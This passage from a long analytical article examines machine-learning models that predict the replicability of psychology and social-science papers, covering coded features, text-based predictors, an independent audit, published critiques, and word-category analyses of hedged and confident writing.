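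Conversely, social psychology's larger share of interactions seems to explain only a little of its lower replication rate. For a rough calculation, suppose 22% of interactions and 47% of other effects replicate in both subfields, as in the psychology project overall. With the two shares of interactions above, 36% of findings in social psychology and 40% in cognitive psychology would replicate. The actual rates were 25% and 50%, so the mix of effect types accounts for about four of the 25 percentage points.

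Altmejd and colleagues connect this to an earlier dispute. One group had found that effects rated as more sensitive to context replicated less often, and a critic replied that the pattern merely reflected differences between subfields. Altmejd's team points out that many other variables also differ between the subfields. With 131 studies, a model has too few examples to separate them.

They also warn that the lower replication rate for interactions may be spurious. Interactions need larger samples, so their replications may have had less power than replications of other effects. In that case, the feature would partly measure how well replicators can test interactions, and a failed replication would be weaker evidence against the original finding. A model trained on these outcomes would still predict them correctly, but a low score would not mean the interaction was false.

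The team nonetheless considers the gap striking, and points to measurement error and p-hacking as other reasons to expect it.

### Length, authors, payment and citations

In the regression, longer papers, more authors and unpaid participants were all associated with a lower chance of replication. The number of citations ranked high among the predictors in the random forest. Unlike p-values and interactions, none of these features has a direct mathematical link to replicability, so any explanation has to lie in other factors they correlate with.

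Experimental economists, for example, usually pay participants according to their decisions, while psychologists often give course credit. Findings replicated more often in the economics project than in the psychology project, so a lack of payment may lower a forecast largely because it identifies a psychology study. Other differences in compensation had no robust connection with replication, nor did differences between the original and the replication in language, location or type of participant.

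The evidence on whether authors' characteristics help predict replication is mixed. The Open Science Collaboration found a correlation of only −0.07 between the original team's experience and expertise and replication success, and concluded that the strength of the evidence mattered more than who had produced it. Altmejd and colleagues interpreted their results as contradicting this conclusion, because accuracy rose when they added features beyond the p-value and effect size. But that gain came from the whole group of added features, so it can't be credited to the authors' characteristics. Removing gender composition and seniority, which the team discusses as a possible source of discrimination, would reduce accuracy only slightly. A model might still reconstruct them from other features, as it did with subfield.

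In the psychology project, how surprising the original effect seemed was one of the stronger correlates of replication (−0.24), though somewhat weaker than the original effect size (0.30) and p-value (−0.33). A person has to judge how surprising an effect is, whereas Altmejd and colleagues used only objective features in their models.

### The registered test on 21 new studies

The team's registered forecasts for the *Nature* and *Science* experiments were right in 15 of 21 cases (71%), with an AUC that the paper gives as 0.72 in one place and 0.73 in another. This is close to the cross-validated result, which suggests the leak in model selection did little harm. But 15 out of 21 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 50% to 86%, and predicting success every time would have been right in 13 cases.

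Human forecasters made smaller errors on average than the forest. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the forecast probability and the outcome, and always answering 50% gives 0.50. The forest scored 0.43, a survey of researchers 0.35 and a prediction market 0.30. The difference between the forest and the market was statistically significant (p = 0.012) despite the small sample.

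A model can be right 71% of the time and still have an error of 0.43 because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. A forecast of 0.55 for a study that replicates counts as correct, but its error is 0.45. When the forest and the human forecasters disagreed, the forest often wrongly predicted failure. This may be because 43% of the studies in its training data had replicated, compared with 62% of the new ones.

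On 55 earlier studies, however, the model had done somewhat better than the markets, which were right 65.5% of the time. A second version of the model, which predicted how much of the original effect size would remain, generalized less well. It explained 19% of the variation in cross-validation but 7% in the new studies, a drop that can indicate overfitting.

### Extracting features automatically

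People had to find and code the features in each of these papers, which limits how many papers such a model can score. *Predicting the Reproducibility of Social and Behavioral Science Papers Using Supervised Learning* (Wu, Nivargi and colleagues, 2021) describes software that produces 41 features from a paper's PDF and records from citation databases.

| Type | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
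| Bibliometric | 13 | citations per year, share of self-citations, age of the paper, university rank |
| Semantic | 10 | whether citations concern background, methods or results; funding; subject |
| Statistical | 7 | smallest p-value, number of tests, sample size |
| Venue | 6 | citation measures for the journal |
| Author | 5 | number of authors, their average number of publications |

The pipeline added many measures of reputation and citation but has no feature for effect size or interactions. It also uses the smallest p-value anywhere in the paper, whereas Altmejd and colleagues recorded the p-value of the result that the replicators tested. If the main finding has p = 0.04 and a routine check that participants understood the instructions has p = 0.0001, the pipeline records 0.0001.

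Sample size was hard to extract. In a check on 37 papers, the software found 99% of the sample sizes, but only 59% of the numbers it labeled as sample sizes were correct. In the main data set of 139 papers with known outcomes, it produced a value for just 14. Wu and colleagues therefore dropped sample size, along with the range of p-values and the sign that precedes the p-value, and trained their classifiers on the other 38 features.

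They reported which features mattered, but not in which direction. They ranked features by an F-test, which measures how much a feature's average differs between papers that replicated and papers that didn't. The share of self-citations came first, followed by the number of authors and the number of influential references. Of the nine features they finally selected, only the number of statistical tests came from the statistical group, and the smallest p-value was not selected. They also ranked features by mutual information, which can detect relationships of any shape, but they seem to have listed the lowest-scoring features instead of the highest. The list contains features that scored at or near zero and omits the number of authors, which scored 0.72 on a scale where the top feature scores 1.

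The classifiers' results give little reason to trust the ranking. Wu and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of positive labels that are correct) and recall (the share of positive papers that the classifier finds). The best F1 on the 38 features was 0.68, from a classifier with a recall of 0.99. That classifier may have done little more than label every paper positive, which would give a recall of 1 and, if half the papers were positive, an F1 of 0.67.

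Citation features also have a timing problem. Most of the 139 papers appeared in 2008, and the psychology project published its replications in 2015. The software counts citations up to the present, so its totals include years in which other researchers could already know whether a finding had replicated. A new manuscript has no citations, so a model trained on these totals would have to score it without them.

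Later systems kept the 41 features, but the papers describing them reported less about the features' importance. *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (2021) introduced simulated traders that bet on replication outcomes. According to *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration* (2022), that market's 89.4% accuracy covers only the roughly one-third of test papers on which the traders bet. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained such traders on 402 replications and reported no ranking of features. Without human participants, their market priced all 30 test claims as likely to replicate. Each trader represents a study from the training data and buys contracts on papers that resemble it. Since 34 of the 41 features are not statistical,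 two papers can count as similar because of their journals and citation records even if one has much stronger evidence.

In *Toward A Robust Method for Understanding the Replicability of Research*, Gelman, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a system that links each sample size and test to a particular study within a paper, so a small sample in one experiment need not count against another. (The lead author is Ben Gelman, not the statistician Andrew Gelman.) The system also extracts how many participants the researchers excluded and why, how they compensated participants, and how readable, subjective and positive each paragraph is.

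The team used almost none of this in its published forecasts. Its random forest received only the p-value and whether the paper reported an effect size. It classified 10 of 11 test cases correctly, though two of the cases were experiments from the same paper. The researchers acknowledge that the test set was too small to determine which combination of features works best. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* reports larger tests of three later systems, which drew on methods such as synthetic markets, coded features and argument structures. All three failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not.

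## Models trained on the text of papers

Coding a paper's features takes a lot of work. Altmejd and colleagues had people do it, and the software that Wu, Nivargi and colleagues wrote for the job usually failed to produce a sample size. A text-based predictor avoids the problem by taking the paper's words as its input. Yang Yang, Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi published the best-known predictor of this kind in 2020. In 2023 they used a newer version to score 14,126 psychology papers, and two groups of critics responded with letters to the journal.

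### From words to a score

According to Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Weed Out Faulty Scientific Research* (2020), Uzzi's team set aside the data, models and sample sizes that reviewers usually inspect and kept only the prose description of the study, which Uzzi calls the "narrative". The idea came from discourse analysis, a branch of psychology whose findings suggest that people unknowingly phrase their sentences differently depending on how confident they are. Uzzi thought that a researcher's half-conscious worries about an experiment might affect the wording of the write-up.

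A classifier needs numbers as input, so the team had to convert the words into numbers. They counted how often each word appeared next to every other word in two million scientific abstracts. An algorithm can use such counts to give each word a vector, or list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. "Reaction" and "latency" tend to appear near the same words, so their vectors are closer to each other than to the vector for "attitude".

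Models also represent a whole paper as a vector, usually by averaging the vectors of its words, with more weight on some words than on others. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos, who rebuilt the 2023 version, list the weighting scheme TF-IDF among its components. TF-IDF gives a word more weight the more often it appears in the paper and less weight the more papers it appears in, so "the" gets almost no weight and "oxytocin" gets a lot.

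Suppose each word's vector had only two numbers, with (0.9, 0.1) for "reaction", (0.8, 0.2) for "latency" and (0.1, 0.9) for "attitude". With equal weights, a text that used "reaction" twice and "attitude" once would have the average vector (0.63, 0.37). If the text used "latency" instead of "reaction", the average would be (0.57, 0.43), which is nearly the same. Real vectors usually have hundreds of numbers, but they work the same way, so a classifier can recognize two papers as similar even if they share few words. Averaging also discards word order, so the vector mostly records what a paper is about and which methods it describes.

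In the last step, the team fitted a classifier to 96 psychology papers with known replication outcomes, 60% of which had failed to replicate. The 2023 version combined a random forest with a logistic regression. Only this step needs replication outcomes, so the team could use two million abstracts to learn how scientific words relate to one another, a task for which 96 papers are far too few. Luo, Li and colleagues, in *Research Replication Prediction Using Weakly Supervised Learning*, addressed the same shortage by also training their predictor on articles with no known replication outcome.

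### Accuracy or AUC

The team then tested the model on several hundred other papers that researchers had already tried to replicate. The paper's abstract, reprinted in UC Santa Barbara's *Professor Brian Uzzi Publishes in PNAS* (2020), gives "accuracy levels of 0.65 to 0.78", which Kellogg Insight reported as correct predictions 65 to 78 percent of the time. But *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yang, 2019), an earlier conference abstract, gives "AUC levels up to 0.78" for 317 such studies, so at least the upper figure is probably an AUC.

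Judging by two models with similar AUCs, a model with an AUC of 0.78 would be right about 70% of the time, not 78%. Altmejd and colleagues' random forest had a median AUC of 0.79 and classified 69% of studies correctly. The 2023 version of the text model had an AUC of 0.74 and an accuracy of 68%.

The distinction matters for the team's claim that the model performs about as well as prediction markets. Kellogg Insight puts the markets' accuracy at 71 to 85 percent, but comparing that range with the model's 65 to 78 may mix two different measures. The model is clearly faster, since a market takes months to assess 100 papers and the model takes hours.

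The outcomes in these tests also existed before the model did, so the tests are a weaker check than registered forecasts.

### Text against reported statistics

The team found that the model was more accurate when they trained it on a paper's text than on its reported statistics. In Kellogg Insight's 2023 article, Uzzi explained the difference by saying that a paper may have 5,000 words and only five important numbers. He also said that the numerical values were "basically uncorrelated with replication".

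That last remark is hard to reconcile with other data. In the Open Science Collaboration's psychology project, the original p-value correlated at −0.33 with replication success, and across Altmejd and colleagues' 131 effects the rank correlation was 0.38 in magnitude. The discrepancy may arise because papers report many p-values, while replicators usually test a single result. A model given all the numbers in a paper, with no indication of which belongs to the key finding, would get a much weaker signal.

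Statistical information also remains in the words after the numbers are deleted. Authors still write that an effect was "marginally significant", that they found a "three-way interaction" or that undergraduates took part for course credit, and a model can learn from any of these phrases. This may be why the 2023 version's scores correlated at −0.42 with the papers' p-values and 0.31 with their sample sizes, although the team had removed both from the input. The text may have done better in the comparison partly because it contains much of this statistical information as well as the topic, the method and the kind of participants.

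None of this requires authors to reveal their doubts unconsciously, as Uzzi proposes they do. In his example, participants arrive soaking wet on a rainy day. The researchers decide that the rain didn't matter, but the thought of it subtly changes how they write. A model that averages word vectors is poorly suited to detecting such a change, because rewording one 20-word sentence in a 5,000-word paper would affect about 0.4% of the words in the average.

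### Tests for bias that found none

Yang, Wu and Uzzi also checked the model for bias and found no evidence of it from topics, journals, disciplines, base rates of failure, persuasion words, or novelty words such as "remarkable" and "unexpected". They did find that n-grams, or sequences of consecutive words, correlated with replication.

According to Kellogg Insight, the team tested for some of these biases by adding details such as the authors' gender and their institutions' prestige to the training data and rerunning the experiments, and the predictions hardly changed.

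This procedure makes sense for information that the text doesn't contain. It is much less informative about journals and disciplines, because the text often reveals them. A paper full of "stimuli", "trials" and "reaction times", for example, is probably from cognitive psychology. Adding a discipline label will leave the predictions unchanged if the model doesn't use the discipline, but also if it relies heavily on the discipline and already infers it from the vocabulary. The random forest built on coded features could do without its subfield labels for the same reason.

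The small number of papers is another limitation. With 96 papers, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be statistically significant. If the model's scores had a true correlation of 0.20 with some feature of the wording, a test on 96 papers would detect it only half the time, and it would detect a true correlation of 0.15 only 31% of the time. Even a test on all 317 of the later papers would miss a correlation of 0.15 about a quarter of the time. A null result with samples of this size rules out a strong dependence on novelty words, but not a modest one.

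The tests could also find only the biases that somebody had thought to look for. Uzzi admits that the team can't tell exactly which patterns the model uses, but argues that bias is easier to remove from a machine than from a person, which is true only of biases that someone has found. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, makes a related point in the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *‘An Existential Crisis’ for Science*. She thinks that, besides testing a model on held-back data, developers have to ask which factors it responds to and whether these approximate the real process. Her example is self-driving cars that misread slightly altered stop signs, a mistake that human drivers don't make.

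### Scoring 14,126 papers

In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) enlarged the training set to 388 entries, then applied the model to nearly every paper published in six leading psychology journals between 2000 and 2019. The model gives each paper a score from 0 to 1, which they interpret as the chance that a manual replication would succeed.

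| Papers | Mean score |
|---|---|
| All 14,126 | 0.42 |
| Experiments | 0.39 |
| Other designs | 0.50 |
| Personality psychology | 0.55 |
| Organizational psychology | 0.50 |
| Developmental psychology | 0.36 |

These averages come from Kellogg Insight, Medical Xpress' *New AI tool identifies factors that predict the reproducibility of psychology research* (2023) and the University of Notre Dame's *Machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research*. Because the scores varied so much, the team concluded that one figure is probably not enough to describe the replicability of all psychology.

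Experiments scored lower than other designs in every subfield, so differences in how many experiments each subfield runs can't fully explain the gap. Uzzi finds this surprising because random assignment makes experiments the best way to establish causes. He suggests that researchers leave failed experiments unpublished and that many experiments test only undergraduates, who may differ between universities. Sample size may also contribute, since surveys usually have more participants than laboratory experiments. Vu and Faridani's comparison of observational designs with randomized trials in economics points the same way.

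The team also offered explanations for the differences between the subfields. Developmental psychologists study children and the life course, and large samples for such studies are hard to collect under controlled conditions. According to Uzzi, organizational psychologists care about practical outcomes that occur regularly in real organizations, such as how people respond to financial rewards.

Wu, Yang and Uzzi also compared the scores with information from outside the papers. Authors with more publications and more citations over their careers tended to have papers with higher scores. Neither the prestige of their universities nor the number of citations to the paper itself made a significant difference. Papers that received more media attention scored lower, and Uzzi describes this as the biggest correlate of failure among the published studies. Yang's explanation is that the media prefer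 surprising findings, which earlier work had linked to failed replications. Average scores rose between 2010 and 2019.

### Scores are not replications

Almost all of these results describe the model's output, since nobody repeated the 14,126 studies. The average of 0.39 for experiments means that the wording of papers about experiments is closer to that of papers that failed to replicate than the wording of survey papers is. Whether this indicates that the experiments themselves are less replicable depends on how well the model works on each kind of paper.

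An AUC of 0.74 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4 between a model's scores and the real outcomes. If media attention has a correlation of −0.3 with the scores, its correlation with actual replication could be anywhere from −0.99 to +0.75. The true value is unlikely to be near either extreme, but even its sign is uncertain. The model has no information about media coverage. If journalists favor social psychology, and the model gives low scores to papers that use the field's vocabulary, media attention would correlate negatively with the scores even if covered and ignored papers within social psychology replicated equally often.

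The average of 0.42 is also weak evidence about psychology as a whole. A model with only moderately useful cues gives most papers a score near the success rate in its training data. That rate was 40% among the 96 papers used to train the first version. The average may therefore largely reflect the replication projects' earlier results for other papers.

The rise in scores after 2010 also has two possible explanations. Psychologists began to use larger samples and register their analysis plans during those years, which should have made findings more reliable. They also began to write differently, partly because they had new practices to describe, and the model would respond to a change in vocabulary whether or not the research had improved.

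The team checked some of the correlates against actual replications. Yang says in the University of Notre Dame release that replication success was positively related to the first author's cumulative citation impact, as were the machine scores. Success was unrelated to how often other researchers had cited the paper, both among manually replicated studies and among the scored papers. These two results are better supported than the one about media attention, for which the release mentions only the machine scores. But the finding on authors' records conflicts with the psychology project, where the original team's experience and expertise hardly correlated with success.

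Later writers have tended to drop the distinction between predicted and actual replication. In *Predicting replicability*, Munafo (2025) tells psychologists that an author's track record is positively related to the likelihood of replication and that media coverage is associated with poor replicability. *The hidden complexity of the simple world of basic experimental psychology* reports the 36% success rate of real replications alongside the machine estimates, which it says show "a similar picture". Wu, Yang and Uzzi encourage this reading in the abstract of the original paper, where they write that experiments "replicate at a significantly lower rate".

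### An audit of the model

Mottelson and Kontogiorgos tried to replicate the replicability model. The original team gave them the data and parts of its Java code, and they rebuilt the model in Python. They found that 37 of the 388 training entries were duplicates. Three more had contradictory labels because replications of the same study had produced different results. They removed these 40 entries and trained an improved version on the remaining 348.

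| | Original model | Direct rerun | Cleaned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training entries | 388 | 388 | 348 |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 68% | 63% | 70% |
| Correlation of scores with p-value | −0.42 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| … with sample size | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| … with number of words | – | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| … with number of nouns | – | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Language features correlated with scores | – | 34% | 40% |

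If researchers divide the data into five parts at random, two copies of a paper end up in different parts about 80% of the time, and the model can then score well by memorizing papers. Computer scientists call this leakage, and Kapoor and Narayanan found that it affected at least 294 studies in 17 fields. When they corrected it in research on predicting civil wars, the complex models no longer outperformed older methods.

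The cleaned version's AUC was slightly higher than the original's, so duplicates probably don't account for most of the model's accuracy. But Mottelson and Kontogiorgos also tuned the model's settings and changed how it processed the text, which could have hidden a loss of accuracy from the cleaning. With about 350 papers, an AUC is uncertain by roughly 0.05 in either direction, too much to rank the two versions. The audit still supports the team's basic claim that the words of a paper contain some information about whether it will replicate, at least among papers like those in the training set.

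The cleaned version reached an AUC in the mid-0.70s without word vectors, which encode word associations learned from two million abstracts. It used only a random forest and TF-IDF weights, which measure how prominent each word is in a paper. This counts against the idea that the model succeeds by detecting relationships between words that are too subtle for human readers to notice.

Mottelson and Kontogiorgos then examined what the scores correlated with in 100 papers. The scores still correlated with p-value and sample size, although the correlation with p-value was only about half as strong as in the original study. They also computed 220 standard measures of language for each paper. In the direct rerun, 75 of these measures correlated with the scores at p < 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce about 11. The 75 are far from independent, because many of the measures overlap. For example,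 a paper with more words also has more nouns. Five correlations remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

One of the five was the number of named entities, which are mentions of particular people, places, organizations and the like. Papers with more of them tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.45. That is about as strong as the correlation with sample size and twice as strong as the one with p-value. A larger sample should help a finding replicate for statistical reasons, but there is no comparable reason to expect fewer names to help.

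The auditors conclude that the model learns from language style, which may differ systematically between subdisciplines. The correlations make this plausible but don't prove it. A model whose scores rise with the number of nouns might be responding to something that accompanies nouns, such as a detailed method section. The letter also doesn't report whether the 75 language features correlate with the outcomes of real replications. If they do, they are valid markers of replicability, though an author could easily change them.

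The same caution applies to the correlations with p-values and sample sizes that Wu, Yang and Uzzi presented as a sign that the model measures something relevant to replication. Social and cognitive psychologists report different p-values and recruit different numbers of participants, so a model that only recognized the subfield would also produce such correlations.

### Subfield, journal and house style

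Mottelson and Kontogiorgos point out that in the 2023 study, a paper's subfield depends mostly on the journal that published it. This makes the differences between subfields very hard to interpret. Developmental psychology's low average could mean that its findings are less replicable. It could also mean that editors at that journal accept weaker studies than editors elsewhere, including at other journals that publish developmental research. Or the journal's word limits, required sections and preferred terms might make its papers resemble papers in the training data that failed to replicate, whatever the quality of the research.

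All of these explanations predict the same low average, and scoring thousands more papers from the same journals would not help to choose between them. If every paper in one journal is developmental and every developmental paper is in that journal, no regression can separate the effect of the journal from the effect of the subfield. A researcher would need developmental papers from several journals and papers from several subfields in the same journal. To isolate house style, the researcher would have to compare different write-ups of the same study. To find out whether the findings are less replicable, and not just lower-scoring, somebody would have to run replications.

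Existing replications are of limited help. The psychology project shows that replicability can actually differ between subfields, but all 97 of the significant findings it tried to replicate came from cognitive or social psychology, so it has no results for developmental, clinical or organizational psychology.

The audit gives a reason to doubt the developmental result. When Mottelson and Kontogiorgos recomputed the averages with their cleaned model, developmental psychology's score rose notably. The original team had attributed the low score to the difficulty of recruiting children, but the cleaned model differed only in 40 training entries and some technical choices about how to process the text.

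Something similar may affect the comparison between experiments and other designs. Papers about experiments use distinctive words, such as "condition", "manipulation" and "primed". If a few dozen social psychology experiments in the training set used these words and failed to replicate, the model could lower the score of every experiment in the six journals, including those in subfields where experiments replicate well. The team found lower scores for experiments in all six subfields, which would be expected if experiments really are less replicable, but also if the model applies the same penalty to experimental vocabulary everywhere.

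### Do longer papers score higher or lower?

In the audit, the text model gave higher scores to papers with more words, but in Altmejd and colleagues' regression, longer papers were less likely to replicate. The first result concerns a model's output and the second concerns real outcomes, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the model is supposed to predict those outcomes, so the opposite signs need some explanation.

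The results may differ partly because the regression held other features constant, while the audit reported simple correlations. For example, one journal might publish reports of about 4,000 words, 30% of which replicate, and another might publish articles of about 10,000 words, 50% of which replicate. If the longer papers within each journal do slightly worse, a simple correlation across both journals will show that longer papers replicate more often, but a regression that controls for journal will show the opposite.

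The two groups of papers also differ in field, since Altmejd and colleagues included experiments from economics and the text model was built for psychology. In a collection of papers from several fields, length partly indicates a paper's field, so the sign of the correlation depends on which fields the collection includes and how well each replicates.

An author who wanted a higher score from both models would have to lengthen the manuscript for one and shorten it for the other.

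### The case against using the scores, and the reply

Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton University, led the second group of critics. Their letter, *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023), makes a broader criticism than the audit, and two of the critics explain the argument in Normal Tech's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*. They first object to applying a model trained on 388 papers to over 14,000 others. The training papers came largely from prestigious journals, and other researchers had considered each of them important enough to replicate. Many of the papers in the 2023 study came from different journals and subfields, and even a small change in the kind of data a machine learning model receives can greatly change its accuracy.

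This objection is strongest for the studies where the model would be most useful. Uzzi recommends it for studies that take ten years or involve people who are hard to reach, because these are hard to repeat, but that also means they hardly ever appear in the training data. A model that works well on quick experiments with students could be badly wrong about a decade-long study of a rare population, and there would be no replications to expose the error.

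The critics' second objection is that authors can easily change the text features the model uses. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people base decisions on it. Researchers whose draft gets a low score could rethink the study, as Uzzi hopes, but rewriting their sentences would be much less work. The temptation to do that would grow if money depended on the score. The team suggested in its 2020 paper that the model could support SCORE, and a team member later told an interviewer that it could be useful to funding agencies. Style probably also varies between regions of the world, so errors might affect some groups of authors more than others.

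Wu, Yang and Uzzi answered both letters in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos* (2023). The two critics complain in Normal Tech that the reply doesn't address the substance of their points. They do acknowledge one relevant test, in which the team trained a model on one subfield in its data and checked that it generalized to another. This reasonably answers the suggestion that the model only recognizes the style of a particular subfield. It doesn't settle the first objection, because both subfields consist of papers that somebody chose to replicate.

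In the 2024 Northwestern Institute for Policy Research article, Uzzi also defends the approach on practical grounds, arguing that the 5,000 to 12,000 words of a typical paper contain valuable information that nobody was using, that replicating everything by hand is too expensive, and that researchers have no other tool for diagnosing their own blind spots. The team wants to help researchers decide which studies to repeat first, not to replace replications, and a predictor can be useful for setting priorities without being very accurate.

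A rough calculation supports this. Suppose 60 of 100 papers would fail to replicate, and a laboratory can test only 20. It would find about 12 failures by picking papers at random, and about 17 by picking the 20 with the lowest scores from a model with an AUC of 0.74, assuming the scores of replicable and non-replicable papers follow bell curves with the same spread. Errors also do less harm when the score is used to choose papers for replication, because a sound study with an unfairly low score gets a replication, which it will probably pass, whereas nobody would discover the mistake if a funding agency used the same score to reject applications.

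The calculation depends on the AUC staying at 0.74 for papers that nobody selected for replication, which Crockett and colleagues doubt. Resolving the disagreement requires forecasts for new papers, followed by replications, because more analysis of the same 388 entries can't settle it.

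## Hedged, confident and promotional wording

A model that averages word vectors can predict replication, but it can't be used to tell which kinds of words matter. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, therefore counted words in categories such as certainty and positive emotion, and compared studies that had replicated with studies that hadn't. Their results are the most direct evidence on whether confident or promotional writing is more common in studies that fail to replicate, although none of their categories measures hedging or hype well.

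### How much the words add

The team assembled 299 studies from psychology and behavioral economics that other researchers had tried to repeat, and they succeeded 42% of the time. About a third of the studies came from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology. The team analyzed the full paper, the abstract and the focal study, which is the text from methods to discussion about the experiment the replicators chose to repeat.

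They turned each text into numbers in two ways. One was a text embedding, which averages the vectors of the text's words. They learned these word vectors from 2,420 other articles. The other was a set of style measures, mostly from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that calculates what share of a text's words belongs to each of dozens of word lists. They also scored how easy the text is to read and how closely it follows the shape of a typical story.

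The unusually extensive controls included the original p-value, effect size, post-hoc power and number of participants, the type of effect, the year, citations, the authors' gender and seniority, the discipline, 43 topic keywords and the project that ran the replication. The team fitted ridge regressions, which shrink every weight towards zero, to 80% of the studies, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 10,000 random splits.

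| Average AUC | Focal study | Full paper | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls alone | 0.696 | 0.696 | 0.675 |
| Text embedding alone | 0.703 | 0.699 | 0.646 |
| Style measures alone | 0.683 | 0.671 | 0.572 |
| Everything | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.666 |
| Splits in which everything beat the controls | 70% | 64% | 44% |

Ranking studies by the words of the focal study worked about as well as ranking them by all the controls. Adding the words to the controls raised the AUC by only 0.03, so the controls already contained most of the information in the words. The 70% is not a confidence level, because all 10,000 splits use the same 299 studies.

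The gain also depends on the type of model. In the supplement by Herzenstein and colleagues, adding all the text raised the AUC by 0.008 with elastic net, a regression similar to ridge, but lowered it from 0.682 to 0.677 with XGBoost, which combines decision trees. They present the ridge regression because it performed best, and describe the other models as not meaningfully different.

In abstracts, the text did not help at all. The team's explanation is that many journals prescribe how authors must write them.

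A stricter test was to train the model on papers published before 2012 and predict the outcomes of 63 later studies. Adding the focal study's text to the controls raised the AUC from 0.673 to 0.820, a much larger gain than in the random splits. This is encouraging because a real predictor has to score papers newer than its training data, but with 63 studies each AUC is uncertain by 0.12 or more in either direction. For example, the analysis of abstracts left out studies with a missing or very short abstract, which reduced the test set from 63 to 54, and the AUC of the controls alone rose from 0.673 to 0.767.

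The team also compared the model's forecasts with prediction-market prices for 99 of the studies. The correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.61 when they added the text, and they conclude that the traders also picked up on the wording. A simpler explanation is that the model's training data included the outcomes of those 99 studies, so extra inputs helped it fit these outcomes more closely. Market prices were also higher for studies that replicated, averaging 0.72 compared with 0.52 for the others, so the correlation with prices could have risen even if no trader paid attention to the wording.

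### Which words went with success and failure

The team ran a separate logistic regression for each word category to find out which ones mattered. Each regression included the controls, but with fewer topic keywords. The coefficients below are for the focal study's text. A positive coefficient means that studies with more words in that category replicated more often.

| Category | Frequent examples | Coefficient (standard error) |
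|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | each, more, all | +0.47 (0.17) |
| Prepositions | of, in, to | +0.36 (0.17) |
| Auxiliary verbs | were, was, is | +0.31 (0.17) |
| Certainty | all, positive, completed | +0.30 (0.15) |
| Question words | which, when, whether | +0.26 (0.15) |
| Future tense | then, will, may, predicted | −0.26 (0.16) |
| First person plural | we, our, us | −0.29 (0.17) |
| Seeing | showed, revealed | −0.30 (0.16) |
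| Story-like tension | – | −0.36 (0.17) |
| Anxiety | aversion, pressure, fear | −0.41 (0.18) |
| Abstraction index | – | −0.41 (0.19) |
| Touch and feeling | feel, hand, weight | −0.42 (0.18) |
| Positive emotion | positive, value, strong | −0.43 (0.18) |
| Semicolons | – | −0.48 (0.18) |

Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of replication when a study has one standard deviation more words from that category. For a study with a 42% chance of replicating, one standard deviation more quantifiers corresponds to a 54% chance, and one standard deviation more positive-emotion words to a 32% chance.

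Two of the entries are composite measures. The abstraction index is high when a text has few prepositions, quantifiers and articles. The tension score is high when a text resembles a story in which tension builds until about the middle and then resolves. The tension score's coefficient comes from a regression that also included two other story measures. The coefficient for the tension score by itself is −0.32 (p = 0.053).

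Herzenstein and colleagues conclude that the writing in replicable studies is detailed, complex and confident, while the writing in nonreplicable ones is vague and meant to persuade. Length, a simple sign of detail, fits this description, since the sections on studies that replicated averaged 1,801 words, compared with 1,433 for the others, though the controls account for much of that gap.

### Hedging and hype in these categories

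LIWC's closest measure of hedging is its "tentative" list, which includes words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". Its coefficient was −0.06 for the focal study, +0.08 for the full paper and −0.14 for the abstract, with standard errors of about 0.15. None of these differs detectably from zero, so they are not evidence that hedged papers replicate more or less often, although a modest relationship in either direction is still possible.

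The hedges "may" and "might" belong to a separate list of future-tense words, which leaned towards failure. But the most frequent word in that list is "then", and "predicted" and "expected" are also common. An author can use "then" to describe a procedure, as in "participants then saw a picture", or "predicted" to describe a hypothesis, without hedging.

The certainty list also includes words that don't necessarily express confidence. Common ones in these studies are "all", "completed", "total", "accuracy" and "correctly", so "All participants completed the task" counts as confident writing, as does a report on the accuracy of people's memory. Certainty words still gave one of the more stable results, with positive and significant coefficients in the focal study (+0.30), the full paper (+0.51) and the abstract (+0.44). Quantifiers did too (+0.47, +0.50 and +0.38), but the two findings partly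 overlap because "all" is on both lists.

The analysis has no measure of sensational writing. The positive-emotion list comes closest, but its most frequent words in scientific prose are "positive", "value", "greater", "strong" and "support", which authors use to report a positive correlation, a p value or a greater score in one group. "Positive" is also on the certainty list, so each use counts towards one category that goes with success and another that goes with failure. LIWC counts "novel" as a leisure word, along with "music" and "games", and that list tended to go with success.

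Where the words appear also matters, because authors do much of their promotion in titles, abstracts and introductions, and the focal study's text contains none of these. The coefficient for positive-emotion words in abstracts was +0.14 (standard error 0.17). If hype in abstracts were a warning sign, the coefficient should have been negative.

### How many categories survive correction

The supplement gives these one-at-a-time results for 65 features of the focal study's text. Eight had p-values below 0.05: quantifiers, prepositions, certainty, positive emotion, touch and feeling, anxiety, semicolons and the abstraction index. Chance alone would produce about three. The simplest correction for multiple tests divides 0.05 by 65, which requires a p-value below 0.0008. The smallest p-value, for quantifiers, is about 0.006, so no feature passes.

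Eight is more than three, so some of these associations may be real, but the data can't show which. The excess is also weaker evidence than it seems because many features overlap. The abstraction index, for example, consists partly of prepositions and quantifiers with the sign reversed, so it is hardly a separate finding.

Much of the team's description of the two styles rests on weaker results than these eight. They call nonreplicable studies vague on the basis of five features, of which only the abstraction index is significant. Another of the five, impersonal pronouns such as "this" and "that", has a coefficient of −0.02 with a standard error of 0.17. It was included because a LASSO regression, which drops weak features, kept it when all the categories were entered together. The team also treats a third feature, the frequency of "the", "a" and "an", as a sign of vagueness, although in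 the abstraction index more articles mean a less abstract text.

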